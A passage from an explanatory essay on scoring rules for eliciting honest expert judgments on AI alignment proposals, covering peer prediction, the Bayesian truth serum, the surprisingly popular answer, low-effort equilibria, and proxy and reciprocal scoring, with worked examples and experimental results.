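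The proof also assumes that peers are honest and that the panel is large enough for one person's answer not to shift the shares. Few alignment questions have hundreds of qualified judges. Lehmann credits Witkowski and Parkes (2012) with a version for three or more people. For Ana, Ben and Chloe it works like this:

1. Each gives an answer, "promising" or "unpromising", and a forecast of how likely a colleague is to write "promising".
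2. The funder takes Ben's forecast and moves it up if Ana wrote "promising" or down if she wrote "unpromising". The distance is the same either way, and is the largest that keeps both results between 0 and 100%.
3. He scores the altered forecast against Chloe's answer with the quadratic rule and pays Ana the result.
4. He also scores Ana's own forecast against Chloe's answer.

Ana doesn't know whether Ben liked the proposal, but if she liked it, she wants to raise his forecast either way, because her favourable impression is evidence he lacked when he made it. If Ben liked the proposal, he forecast 41%, and Ana's answer moves that to 83% or to zero. Knowing he had liked it, she would put Chloe's chance of liking it at 52%, which is closer to 83%. If Ben disliked it, he forecast 32%, and Ana's answer moves that to 63% or to zero. Knowing he had disliked it, she would put Chloe's chance at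 34%, which is again closer to the higher figure. On a 100-dollar scale, honesty earns Ana about 9 dollars more than lying if she liked the proposal and about 5 dollars more if she didn't.

This version handles only yes-or-no answers, and it still needs a common prior. Radanovic and Faltings extended the small-panel approach to questions with more than two answers. Even the original formula may work with modest panels. When Weaver and Prelec recalculated scores as people joined a survey, the gap between the scores for the two answers stayed fairly stable from 10 respondents to about 36.

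### Choosing an answer that most experts reject

Even if every reviewer is honest, the funder still has to combine their answers into one verdict, most obviously by majority vote. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) instead uses the same answers and forecasts to select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the panel predicted. This rule combines opinions and involves no payments.

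The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while people who said no, many of whom presumably knew about Harrisburg, expected to be outvoted. The average forecast of the "yes" share was therefore too high, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

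The same could happen with alignment proposals. Suppose 90% of reviewers support sound proposals and 60% support proposals with a subtle flaw. A majority vote would approve both kinds. But reviewers who know these figures, and don't know which kind of proposal they are reading, will all forecast support somewhere between 60% and 90%. If the proposal is flawed, actual support will be 60%, which is lower than anyone forecast, so the funder rejects it.

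Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal reasoners would give the same votes with the same confidence. In both, two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one-third say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so no formula based on votes and confidence alone could get both right. People's responses differ only in their forecasts of how others will vote. On average, they predict that 81% will say yes to the first question and 42% to the second.

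Across 490 questions with known answers, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority vote and 24% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could have been chance.

The surprisingly popular rule reduced errors by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions, perhaps because respondents to the latter mostly forecast fairly even splits, which gave the rule little chance to overturn a majority. The closest parallel to a funder looking for rare sound proposals was a study of art prices. A professional shown a $100,000 work had about a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each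 professional knew that expensive works are rare and lowered their estimate accordingly, so the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a work needed only about 25% of the votes to count as expensive.

In theory, the rule is guaranteed to find the best answer given the evidence the panel has. Prelec and colleagues say this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading, and they suggest wording questions to say "given current evidence". Some respondents knew the answers to the state capitals questions, but it's possible that nobody on an alignment panel knows whether a proposal would work on a superhuman system. In that case, the panel's responses would not contain the knowledge the rule needs to identify the correct answer.

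Forecasts can also be uninformative or dishonest. Respondents who find forecasting too hard tend to guess an even split, which moves the result closer to a majority vote. A reviewer who wants a proposal to win can forecast little support for it, so that its actual support looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest deterring this by paying people according to their truth serum scores.

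A further problem in alignment research is that a minority may know it is a minority without being better informed. Suppose 15% of a panel belongs to a school that rejects every proposal of a certain kind, and reviewers expect that school to make up 10%. "Unpromising" will then be surprisingly popular for every such proposal, good or bad. A funder would have trouble noticing, since it takes many questions with known answers to show that the method beats majority vote. In simulations with 50 questions and 30 respondents, its lead was statistically significant only 40% of the time.

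### Invented names, donations and coin flips

Researchers have tested the truth serum mostly on surveys where people have a reason to exaggerate or hide something. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. In their first experiment, with 133 people, they told one group that a method invented by an MIT professor and published in *Science* would reward honesty. They also told this group that the top third of scorers would each earn 25 dollars. In the control group, a randomly chosen third were paid the same amount. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The second experiment, with 117 people, raised that bonus to 25 cents and showed people after each item what they had earned.

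| Share of invented items that people claimed to recognise | Control | Control, with bonus for claiming | Truth serum | Truth serum, with bonus for claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. It barely changed how many real items people said they recognised (57% against 58% in the first experiment), so they weren't just saying no to everything. In the second experiment's truth-serum group, people who claimed a larger share of the invented items tended to have lower total scores (a correlation of −0.60).

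The truth serum didn't help when people were sincerely wrong. Even with it, 54% said they recognised "interjunction", an invented grammatical term that sounds like "interjection", and 43% said they knew a third *Sister Act* film that doesn't exist. An alignment panel that sincerely misremembers a result or finds a bad argument familiar would make the same kind of mistake.

Results on donations are more mixed. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on giving money to a public good. In a real vote, 40% voted to give, while 81% said they would in a hypothetical one. The truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, closing a bit more than a third of the gap. Telling students beforehand that people exaggerate their generosity worked equally well. The truth serum affected only women and people with little experience of such studies, and Lehmann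 infers that it may not work on panels of experienced men. The truth serum worked much better in a later experiment by Weaver and Prelec. People gave 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When it was hypothetical, they said they would give 77% without the truth serum and 47% with it.

Frank and colleagues ran much larger tests. They asked 3,854 online workers to toss a coin five times and paid a cent for every head they reported. An honest group would report about 50% tails. The control group reported 43%, and the group that heard about an honesty-scoring algorithm reported 47%. Higher pay without the algorithm did not make people more honest. Lehmann objects that this is a poor test of the scoring, since everyone knows how often a fair coin lands tails without having to toss one.

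The study closest to an alignment panel is a survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), because it asked them whether they had used questionable practices in their own research. The researchers told some of the psychologists that the truth serum would measure their honesty and that a charity would receive more money if they answered truthfully. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Nobody knows the true figure, so the case for the higher number rests on the assumption that few people would falsely confess to fraud.

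### Testing the promise or the scoring

In nearly all these trials, the researchers told people that honesty would pay but didn't explain how. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to an older technique in which psychologists attach people to a fake lie detector. If people believe the promise, it makes no difference whether the researchers compute any scores. Frank and colleagues concede that "the threat of an angry god" might have produced their own coin-flip result just as well.

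In their third experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the payment for each item after they answered it, with no explanation or request to be honest. These people claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. Overall they claimed 19%, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the group that also got the explanation. Weaver and Prelec reused the payments from the earlier experiment and didn't ask for forecasts, so they tested whether people respond to the right payments, not whether an uninformed group would generate them. People also had 60 items to learn from, whereas a reviewer who judges one proposal and never gets meaningful feedback can't learn this way.

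In an experiment with dice, Frank and colleagues compared the promise alone with the promise plus visible scores. Adding the scores did not significantly change the reported rolls any further, though it did change the distribution of people's totals. In a separate experiment where workers named their own price for a task, visible scores changed the answers noticeably, but there was no benchmark for honest answers to compare them with.

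The promise that honesty pays best can also be false, because it depends on others being honest and on the other assumptions holding. Lehmann cites a study in which honesty did not pay best, and Weaver and Prelec's data contain a similar case. One control group in their first experiment got a bonus for claiming items. So many people in it bluffed that the formula, which was not used to pay them, would have awarded 0.23 points for claiming an invented item and 0.08 for denying it. Alignment researchers are likely to look up the formula and work out that honesty does not always pay best.

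Fully explaining the incentives isn't obviously better. The economics paper *Belief Elicitation* studied a different scoring rule, which economists regard as the best available, by having people report a probability they already knew. When people had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

Two registered reports make it hard to accept Lehmann's conclusion that the promise alone reliably improves accuracy, even if the evidence for the scoring is thin. Reviewers of a registered report approve the hypotheses and analysis before the researchers collect any data, which leaves little room for picking favourable results. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate Schoenegger's earlier finding that the truth serum changed how people answered seven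 questions from experimental philosophy, on subjects such as torture and determinism. With 706 people in four groups, they found no significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary pay on any of the seven questions. One question narrowly missed the threshold (a p-value of 0.007006 against a limit of 0.007), and the study was too small to rule out weak effects. They also found hints that making forecasts changes people's own answers, which would be a problem for a method that relies on those forecasts.

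In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements that most people would be embarrassed to endorse, such as that some groups are inferior to others. If the truth serum made people more candid, agreement should have risen, but it fell from 25 to 23 on a scale from 10 to 50. Paying some of the bonuses halfway through, to show that the researchers would really pay them, made no difference. People who believed that an algorithm was judging them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Neville and Williams also acknowledge that they may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing, in which case lower agreement could be more honest.

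The promise may work better on plain facts, such as whether a coin landed heads, than on attitudes. A judgment about an alignment proposal is closer to an attitude, and it also takes work to form. There is only slight evidence that the truth serum increases effort. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people under the truth serum spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds for people without it. Neville and Williams found longer response times in only one of their two truth-serum groups, and only in the first half of the survey.

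## Agreement that is empty or mistaken

Peer prediction and the truth serum make honesty an expert's best choice if her colleagues are honest. Under either method, a panel can still settle on reports that contain no information about the proposals, and honest, careful experts can still agree on something false. A better payment formula can make empty agreement unprofitable if the funder has many similar questions to ask, but no formula based only on the experts' reports can protect him from a shared mistake.

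### Good pay for saying nothing

Under the 2005 peer-prediction method, with 1 proposal in 10 sound, Ana and Ben each expect 77.47 dollars per proposal if both read carefully and report honestly. If both write "unpromising" every time without reading anything, each gets 90.05 dollars. Neither gains by changing alone, because Ana would get 82.84 dollars for writing "promising" while Ben writes "unpromising". Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, since the reports don't depend on what anyone has seen.

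The three-person version of the truth serum has the same weakness. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all write "promising" and all forecast with certainty that the others will too, each earns the highest payment the formula allows. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that honest answers may earn less.

Every scheme that only compares reports has some uninformative equilibrium, but designers can influence how much it pays. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that with two experts, a single yes-or-no question and no forecasts, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty. Designers have more control when there are more experts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016)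 alters the 2005 method so that honesty pays best, but this version handles only two possible answers and still requires the funder to know the prior.

### The Halloween experiment

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people find these equilibria in practice. Nearly 2,000 online workers played a game about children collecting sweets. In each round, the children visited a house where the sweets were equally likely to be 20% or 70% M&M's, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid each player by comparing the claims. The same three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw the payment table and a summary of the others' earlier claims.

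In the first version, honest players would have earned 91 cents a round on average, while players who all claimed M&M's earned $1.50. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's regardless of what they received rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. In the second version, a match on either sweet paid $1.50, so the payments no longer favoured one of them. Players still settled on gummy bears in 36% of games. Gummy bears were slightly more common, and some players said afterwards they had chosen them for that reason.

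Another group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with about 15% of players in the first version.

The researchers also tried to remove the temptation to make unanimous claims, using two four-player versions of the game. In the first, unanimous claims were no longer an equilibrium. In the second, such claims paid only 15 cents, while players would have earned 50 cents on average if everyone had been honest. Players mostly stopped making unanimous claims but didn't become honest, and no game in either version ended with everyone honest. In the first version, more than half of the players seemed to be choosing almost at random.

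The comparison favours flat pay because honesty took no effort. The players already had the sweet in hand, whereas a reviewer has to read the proposal. When people had to work to find the answer, as in the ball-drawing study by Baillon and colleagues, peer payments did better than a flat fee. Lehmann adds that the simple payments and many rounds made the Halloween game unusually easy to exploit. Shnayder and colleagues mention another 2014 study in which uninformative reports didn't seem to be a problem. Its participants had many possible answers, which makes it harder for everyone to settle on the same one.

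Someone who reviews a single proposal gets no practice at coordinating, but a standing panel that meets every quarter and sees its past verdicts is in much the same position as the Halloween players. If 9 in 10 proposals are unsound, the panel's members can also easily guess which verdict the others would settle on.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

With a single question, the funder can't tell whether two reviewers agree because they both read the proposal or because they both always write the same word. With several questions he can, because people who always write the same word also agree about different proposals. Dasgupta and Ghosh turned this into a payment rule, which in its simplest form works like this:

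1. Ana and Ben each review several proposals, without knowing which ones the funder will use for which step.
2. The funder picks a proposal that both reviewed and gives each of them a point if their reports match.
3. He then picks one of Ana's other reports and one of Ben's reports on a different proposal, and takes a point from each of them if those two match.

If they both always write "unpromising", they gain a point and lose a point, for a total of 0. They also average 0 if they toss coins. If they read carefully and report honestly, they match on the same proposal 59% of the time and on different proposals 54.5% of the time:

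$$0.10\,(0.8^2+0.2^2)+0.90\,(0.3^2+0.7^2)-(0.35^2+0.65^2)=0.590-0.545=0.045$$

The rule also rewards Ana for honestly reporting a minority opinion. Ben reports "promising" on 35% of all proposals and on 41% of those that Ana likes. When she likes a proposal, she therefore expects to gain 0.064 points by reporting "promising" and to lose the same amount by reporting "unpromising", even though Ben is more likely to report "unpromising".

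Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium pays more. Reviewers may differ in accuracy as long as a careful reading is more accurate than a coin toss. The proof also holds if reviewers use different strategies on different proposals.

At $100 a point, reading is worth $4.50 per proposal, the same as under peer betting with a $100 stake. But the funder no longer has to announce an expected share that everybody accepts, because he can use the reviewers' other reports. The incentive is still weak. If a careful reading takes $500 worth of Ana's time, the funder has to pay about $11,100 a point to make up for it. If only 1 proposal in 100 were sound, reading honestly would be worth about 0.005 points per proposal instead of 0.045, and he would have to pay nine times as much per point.

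With more than two possible grades, the rule can reward people for merging different grades into one. Suppose two reviewers grade proposals from 1 to 5, and when one would give a 2, the other would often give a 1. Both can gain by writing 1 whether they think a proposal deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given one another, covering 104 questions. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

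They therefore proposed counting two grades as a match whenever one makes the other more likely than usual. Reviewers then can't earn more with any combination of strategies than by all being honest, and they earn strictly less if they grade without reading the proposals. The funder needs only three proposals if he knows which grades make each other more likely. Otherwise he has to learn this from a large number of proposals. He doesn't need exact probabilities, so reviewers can differ somewhat in how they see proposals.

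There is a little evidence that many-question schemes work in practice. Lehmann describes two trials of a related scheme, the peer truth serum, one with students grading classmates and one with online workers reporting on themselves. Both found small but statistically significant improvements in the data, though participants may not have understood the scheme.

Like Kong's 2019 scheme, all these rules need independent questions that look alike in advance, and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) still describes the many-question approach this way. Forty proposals in one funding round might be similar and independent enough. But there are no obvious similar questions to group with one such as whether any current oversight method would work on a superhuman system. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, call the single-question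 setting harder for this reason.

### Why distorting a report doesn't pay

The subtraction rule is a special case of a general principle. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each expert the mutual information between her report and a colleague's. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $X$ is Ana's impression and $Y$ is Ben's report, the standard version is

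$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

It is zero if the two are unrelated. Suppose Ana turns her impression into a report $R$ by any method she likes, which may include lying or tossing a coin. The total information that $X$ and $R$ together carry about $Y$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(X;Y)+I(R;Y\mid X)\;=\;I(R;Y)+I(X;Y\mid R)$$

The second term on the left is what her report adds about Ben's report for someone who already knows her impression. It is zero because she based her report only on that impression and perhaps a coin flip. The second term on the right can't be negative, so $I(R;Y)$ is at most $I(X;Y)$. This means no distortion can make her report more informative about Ben's than the impression it came from.

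Other measures have the same property, including the sum of the absolute differences between $P(x,y)$ and $P(x)P(y)$. For Ana and Ben this sum is 0.09, twice the 0.045 that the subtraction rule pays them. If Ana wrote "unpromising" for a random half of the proposals she liked, her expected pay under the subtraction rule would halve to 0.0225.

Kong and Schoenebeck show that the 2005 method and the truth serum fit the same framework when both methods use logarithmic scores. But a funder can't calculate mutual information from one pair of reports, because it depends on how often each pair occurs. To pay reviewers based on mutual information without knowing the prior or asking for forecasts, the funder needs many similar questions.

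The principle covers anything Ana might do to her impression of the proposal's soundness, but it doesn't cover her basing her report on something else. This limit matters more for alignment. If she can see a feature that predicts Ben's report better than her own careful judgment does, she will earn more by reporting that feature.

### Two worlds with the same reports

No payment formula can get around this limit, and the argument is short.

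1. The funder's payments depend only on what reviewers write.
2. In one possible world, reviewers respond to soundness, exactly as in the 1-in-10 example.
3. In another possible world, reviewers respond to fashion. One proposal in 10 takes a fashionable approach, and each reviewer finds fashionable proposals promising 80% of the time and others 30% of the time. Fashion has nothing to do with soundness.
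4. Every combination of reports is equally likely in both worlds.

Each reviewer's expected payment is therefore the same in both worlds, whatever the formula, so a scheme that rewards careful judgment in the first world rewards following fashion equally in the second.

Asking reviewers for forecasts as well doesn't help distinguish the two worlds. Reviewers in the second world who understand their colleagues will forecast 41% or 32% support, just as they do in the first, so their truth serum scores will be the same. The surprisingly popular answer will also be the same, even though it identifies sound proposals in the first world and fashionable ones in the second.

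Reviewers in the second world may read every page and sincerely believe they are judging soundness. High scores show that the panel's members are responding to something they have in common, but the funder needs evidence from outside the reports to learn what that is. He could get some by carefully evaluating a few randomly chosen proposals himself.

In most fields, there is good reason to think that competent reviewers respond at least in part to whether the work is sound. Teachers, for example, have marked thousands of essays, and other people have corrected their mistakes in marking. Nobody has had that sort of training on proposals for controlling superhuman systems, because nobody has seen one succeed or fail. Reviewers may still be able to recognise a sound proposal, but their agreement is weak evidence that they can.

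### When skimming pays better than reading

Reviewers may also see both whether an answer is sound and whether it is fashionable, and have to choose which to report. In their 2016 paper on peer grading, Gao and colleagues note that a student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammar at a glance. Students can agree with one another by grading on these features, even though the teacher doesn't want them to. Such a feature is a cheap signal, meaning experts can see it without effort and agree on it, but it gives little information about the answer.

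Suppose half of the proposals include an experiment on a current model, and that this is unrelated to whether they would work on a superhuman one. Ana and Ben can glance at the table of contents and write "promising" if there is an experiment. The subtraction rule then pays as follows:

| What both reviewers do | Matches on the same proposal | Matches on different proposals | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
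| Write "unpromising" every time | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read carefully and report honestly | 59% | 54.5% | 0.045 |
| Judge soundness without ever making a mistake | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |
| Write "promising" if there is an experiment | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Skimming earns 11 times as much as careful reading, before counting the time it saves. It even earns more than infallible judgment would, because the rule rewards agreement on reports that vary from one proposal to the next. The experiment is ideal for producing such agreement because it is easy to see and appears in half of the proposals, whereas few proposals are sound.

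Both reviewers can earn more by relying on any feature they always notice than by reading carefully, as long as it appears in between about 2.3% and 97.7% of proposals. If it appears in half of them, each reviewer could misjudge it a third of the time and still earn slightly more than by reading carefully.

Once the others are skimming, Ana would earn nothing on average by going back to reading, because her impression of soundness is unrelated to whether there is an experiment. Dasgupta and Ghosh found that even a tiny chance of meeting a trustworthy colleague rules out uniform reports. Every strategy earns 0 against people who always write the same word, so a slight chance of an honest peer makes honesty the better strategy. This result depends on their assumption that there is only one thing to observe. Skimming earns 0.5 against colleagues who look for experiments, so reading is better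 for Ana only if more than about 92% of her colleagues also read, even ignoring the extra time it takes her.

A funder might notice that his reviewers agree suspiciously often. But the reviewers could make this less obvious by reporting a low-effort signal that produces exactly the pattern of reports he expects from careful readers. They would earn the same 0.045 without doing the reading. Gao and colleagues proved a general result based on this idea. For any scheme that works without knowing how experts' impressions are distributed, there is some situation in which every expert would do better if they all reported a low-effort signal.

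The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that every panel is in one. According to Shnayder and colleagues, their rule is safe if honest reports on the intended question earn more than the best possible reports on any other feature. An alignment funder would struggle to meet this condition. Even if the funder could arrange for half of the proposals to be sound, reviewers as accurate as Ana and Ben would earn only 0.125 for honest reports.

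None of this requires reviewers to conspire. A reviewer short of time may look for an experiment, a familiar method or a well-known laboratory because these have usually gone with good work. If her colleagues have the same habit, the payments will reinforce it. Language models trained on similar text may also share habits, which matters because Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have proposed using peer prediction to evaluate and train them.

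### Panels that might not share the mistake

An obvious remedy is to recruit reviewers who disagree about what good work looks like. Suppose half of the panel thinks experiments on current models are a good sign and the other half thinks they are a distraction. If Ana doesn't know which half her colleague comes from, basing her rating on the presence of such experiments gains her 0.5 points half of the time and loses her 0.5 points the other half, so this low-effort signal gives her no advantage on average.

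A diverse panel only helps with features that divide its members. Rival schools of alignment research may all still prefer clear writing, and none has experience with superhuman systems. Diversity can also hurt honest reviewers. The method of Shnayder and colleagues allows reviewers to differ, but only if the same answers are positively correlated for every pair of reviewers. If two schools have opposite impressions of which proposals are sound, an honest member of one loses points whenever the funder compares her with an honest member of the other.

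A designer can also rule out shared mistakes by assumption. Srinivasan and colleagues assume conditional independence, as the truth serum does, and ordinary prediction markets rely on the same condition to guarantee honesty. If it holds, only the truth can make experts agree more than they would by chance, which rules out the possibility that they agree because they follow the same fashion.

The reports can't show whether reviewers' judgments are independent of one another once we know whether a proposal is sound, because reviewers who follow fashion would show the same independence once we know whether it is fashionable. With enough reports from three or more reviewers, a funder could test whether a single hidden factor explains their agreement, but he still wouldn't know whether that factor was soundness.

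Another reply is that people tell the truth by default. Miller and colleagues expected raters to settle on honesty as the natural equilibrium, since they often can't communicate and many of them dislike lying. The flat-pay group's results in the Halloween experiment support the claim that many people dislike lying. The other groups' results suggest that people stop treating honesty as the default once they see payments that depend on one another's claims. Alignment researchers care more about their subject than online workers care about imaginary sweets, so they may be more likely to stay honest under such payments. If so, a funder may do as well by paying them a flat fee.

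Rewarding honesty also does not correct mistakes that reviewers share. If a reviewer sincerely believes something false, a scheme that makes her more candid will only record her error more accurately.

### The expert who is right alone

Suppose Ana finds a fatal flaw in a proposal that otherwise looks excellent. She knows that her colleagues will miss it and that 80% of them will find the proposal promising, just as they would if it were sound. Under the subtraction rule, she expects to gain 0.45 points by writing "promising" and to lose 0.45 by writing "unpromising". At 100 dollars a point, telling the funder about the flaw costs her 90 dollars. With a large panel and the truth serum scores calculated earlier, it costs her 182 dollars.

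Knowing about the flaw doesn't help Ana predict any better what Ben will write. In Kong and Schoenebeck's terms, the flaw has no mutual information with his report, so she earns nothing for finding it. The proofs of honesty exclude this case by assuming that each expert has only one impression and that her colleagues' impressions tend to agree with it. Holding a minority opinion is a different problem, because the subtraction rule and the truth serum can both reward it.

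Simple matching has the same limit. Lehmann notes that, in theory, a funder can learn from it at most what the experts already know in common. An alignment funder would probably gain most from knowledge the experts don't share, such as an objection only one person has thought of.

The truth serum can reward a well-informed minority if it is larger than the rest of the panel expects. People who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania were such a minority. If 20% of a panel sees the flaw and the average forecast is that 10% will reject the proposal, "unpromising" is more common than forecast and earns a high score. If Ana is the only one in a panel of 50 who sees it, her answer has a 2% share against the same 10% forecast, and the truth serum penalises her.

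Ana could explain the flaw to her colleagues before they report. If they understood it, they would share her knowledge and honest reporting would be rewarded again. But discussion also lets the panel settle on a signal that takes little effort to assess, or be persuaded by a mistaken argument. A funder could instead keep the first reports separate and score Ana against people who judge the proposal later, after reading her argument. She could then report the flaw without losing out if she expected those judges to recognise it.

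## Forecasting what better-informed judges will say

A funder who scores Ana against later judges is using their answers as a substitute for the truth, so they need to know much more than she does. Suppose again that 1 proposal in 10 is sound, and the funder now asks Ana for a probability and penalises her by the squared distance between her number and Ben's. Her best report is the number she expects Ben to give. If she likes the proposal, she believes it is sound with probability 22.9%. But Ben hasn't heard her impression and probably has an unfavourable one of his own, so on average she expects him to say 11.3%. If she dislikes the proposal, she puts that probability at 3.1% and expects Ben to say 9.3%, so her report hardly depends on what she thinks of the proposal.

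The distortion shrinks if the funder replaces Ben with someone who has gathered several independent impressions.

| Impressions behind the number Ana has to match | Her best report if she likes the proposal | Her best report if she dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 20.4% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 22.4% | 3.3% |
| The truth itself | 22.9% | 3.1% |

The judgment of someone with twenty impressions is almost as good as the answer itself, because Ana expects that person to end up close to the truth, whatever it is. This holds only if the impressions are conditionally independent given the truth, and it fails if all twenty merely reflect fashion.

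### Scoring against a crowd

The cheapest well-informed judge is an average of many forecasts, which usually beats most of the individual ones. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, put such a number, which they call a proxy, in place of the outcome in the quadratic rule. If a forecaster reports $y$ and the proxy $r$ has mean $m$, her expected penalty is

$$E\big[(y-r)^2\big] = (y-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

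Only the first term depends on her report, so honesty is best exactly when $m$ equals her own probability. The proxy can be wrong on every question as long as its errors average out. But if Ana believes 20% for a proposal from a famous laboratory, and thinks the crowd's estimates for such proposals are 15 points too high, she does best by reporting 35%. Witkowski and colleagues accept that real proxies will be slightly biased, but reply that a forecaster would have to know the bias to exploit it. However, alignment researchers often have firm views about which way their colleagues are wrong, and could act on them.

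A plain average also has a less obvious problem. If fifty reviewers form one impression each and never talk, Ana expects the average of their numbers to be 11.3%, just as she expects from Ben alone, because each of them is as cautious as he is. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. Two people each toss it once, see heads and forecast a 68% chance of heads on the next toss. Between them they have seen two heads, which justifies 76%. The remedy is to push the average $\bar y$ towards certainty:

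$$r=\frac{\bar y^{\,\alpha}}{\bar y^{\,\alpha}+(1-\bar y)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=2$, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The right $\alpha$ depends on how much evidence people share. If both had watched the same toss, the average would need no adjustment. The formula also pushes averages away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction when sound proposals are rare. In the 1-in-10 example, a large panel would give a sound proposal an average of 18.9%. The formula would turn that into 5.2%, even though the panel's combined evidence would make it nearly certain that the proposal is sound. Forecasting organisers can tune the adjustment on old questions with known answers, but an alignment funder has few of those.

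Witkowski and colleagues tested the rule on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. They estimate that with 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better of two forecasters about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores, probably because a few outcomes are mostly noise. Lehmann reports that a later study by Atanasov and colleagues (2023) found that proxy scores predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy extremely well in one dataset and hardly at all in another, but didn't explain why.

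The same approach seems to work for ranking AI forecasters. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, scored each language model against an adjusted average of the other models' forecasts. These scores predicted future performance almost as well as scores based on outcomes did, and fluctuated less over time. Scoring against a simple mean or median sometimes worked poorly.

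These results are about ranking. The people in the Good Judgment Project expected real outcomes to decide their scores, so the data can't show whether they would have stayed honest if a crowd average had decided their scores instead. The evidence on incentives comes from an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on low-probability events. Lehmann reports that forecasts were significantly more accurate with proxy scoring than when people were simply asked, and about as accurate as with scoring against outcomes.

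Proxies are well suited to questions about rare events. If forecasts are scored against outcomes, and the events each have a 1% chance, a forecaster who says zero will outscore one who says 1% on about 99 questions out of 100. Scoring against a proxy of 1% favors the forecaster who says 1% every time. This is encouraging for questions about small risks, provided that the crowd's estimate, used as the proxy, is about right.

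### Groups of proven forecasters

A funder who doubts the crowd can choose its members. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for unresolvable questions. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median.

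In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster cares a little about being right and a little about matching the others, so she reports a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks they will say. These are the same in the model because everyone has one unbiased piece of evidence and no prior opinion, so her own evidence is her best guess at both. A larger prize for matching then leads her to put in more effort. If the forecasters share a prior, the prize again pulls their reports towards it, unless the members of each group pool what they know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that discuss freely.

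Karger and colleagues also worry that forecasters will be lazy. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three estimates match. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Matching on any of these numbers is an equilibrium. The researchers argue that if everyone knows one of the three always does the serious modelling, only 500 million remains an equilibrium, because nobody can win without matching her.

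That argument relies on the all-or-nothing prize. Under the median rule that Karger and colleagues use in practice, one diligent forecaster in a group of twelve can't move the median if the other eleven lazily answer zero, so they lose nothing by ignoring her. The organiser needs most forecasters to be diligent, or at least needs everyone to expect that most will be. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to discussion and having outside judges rate the written reasoning.

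### The trial and the pandemic forecasts

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases in New York, the S&P 500 index and the temperature in Sydney. Everyone received $5. One group could also win one of five $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the real outcomes. A second group could win the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. In the third group, a lottery decided who won.

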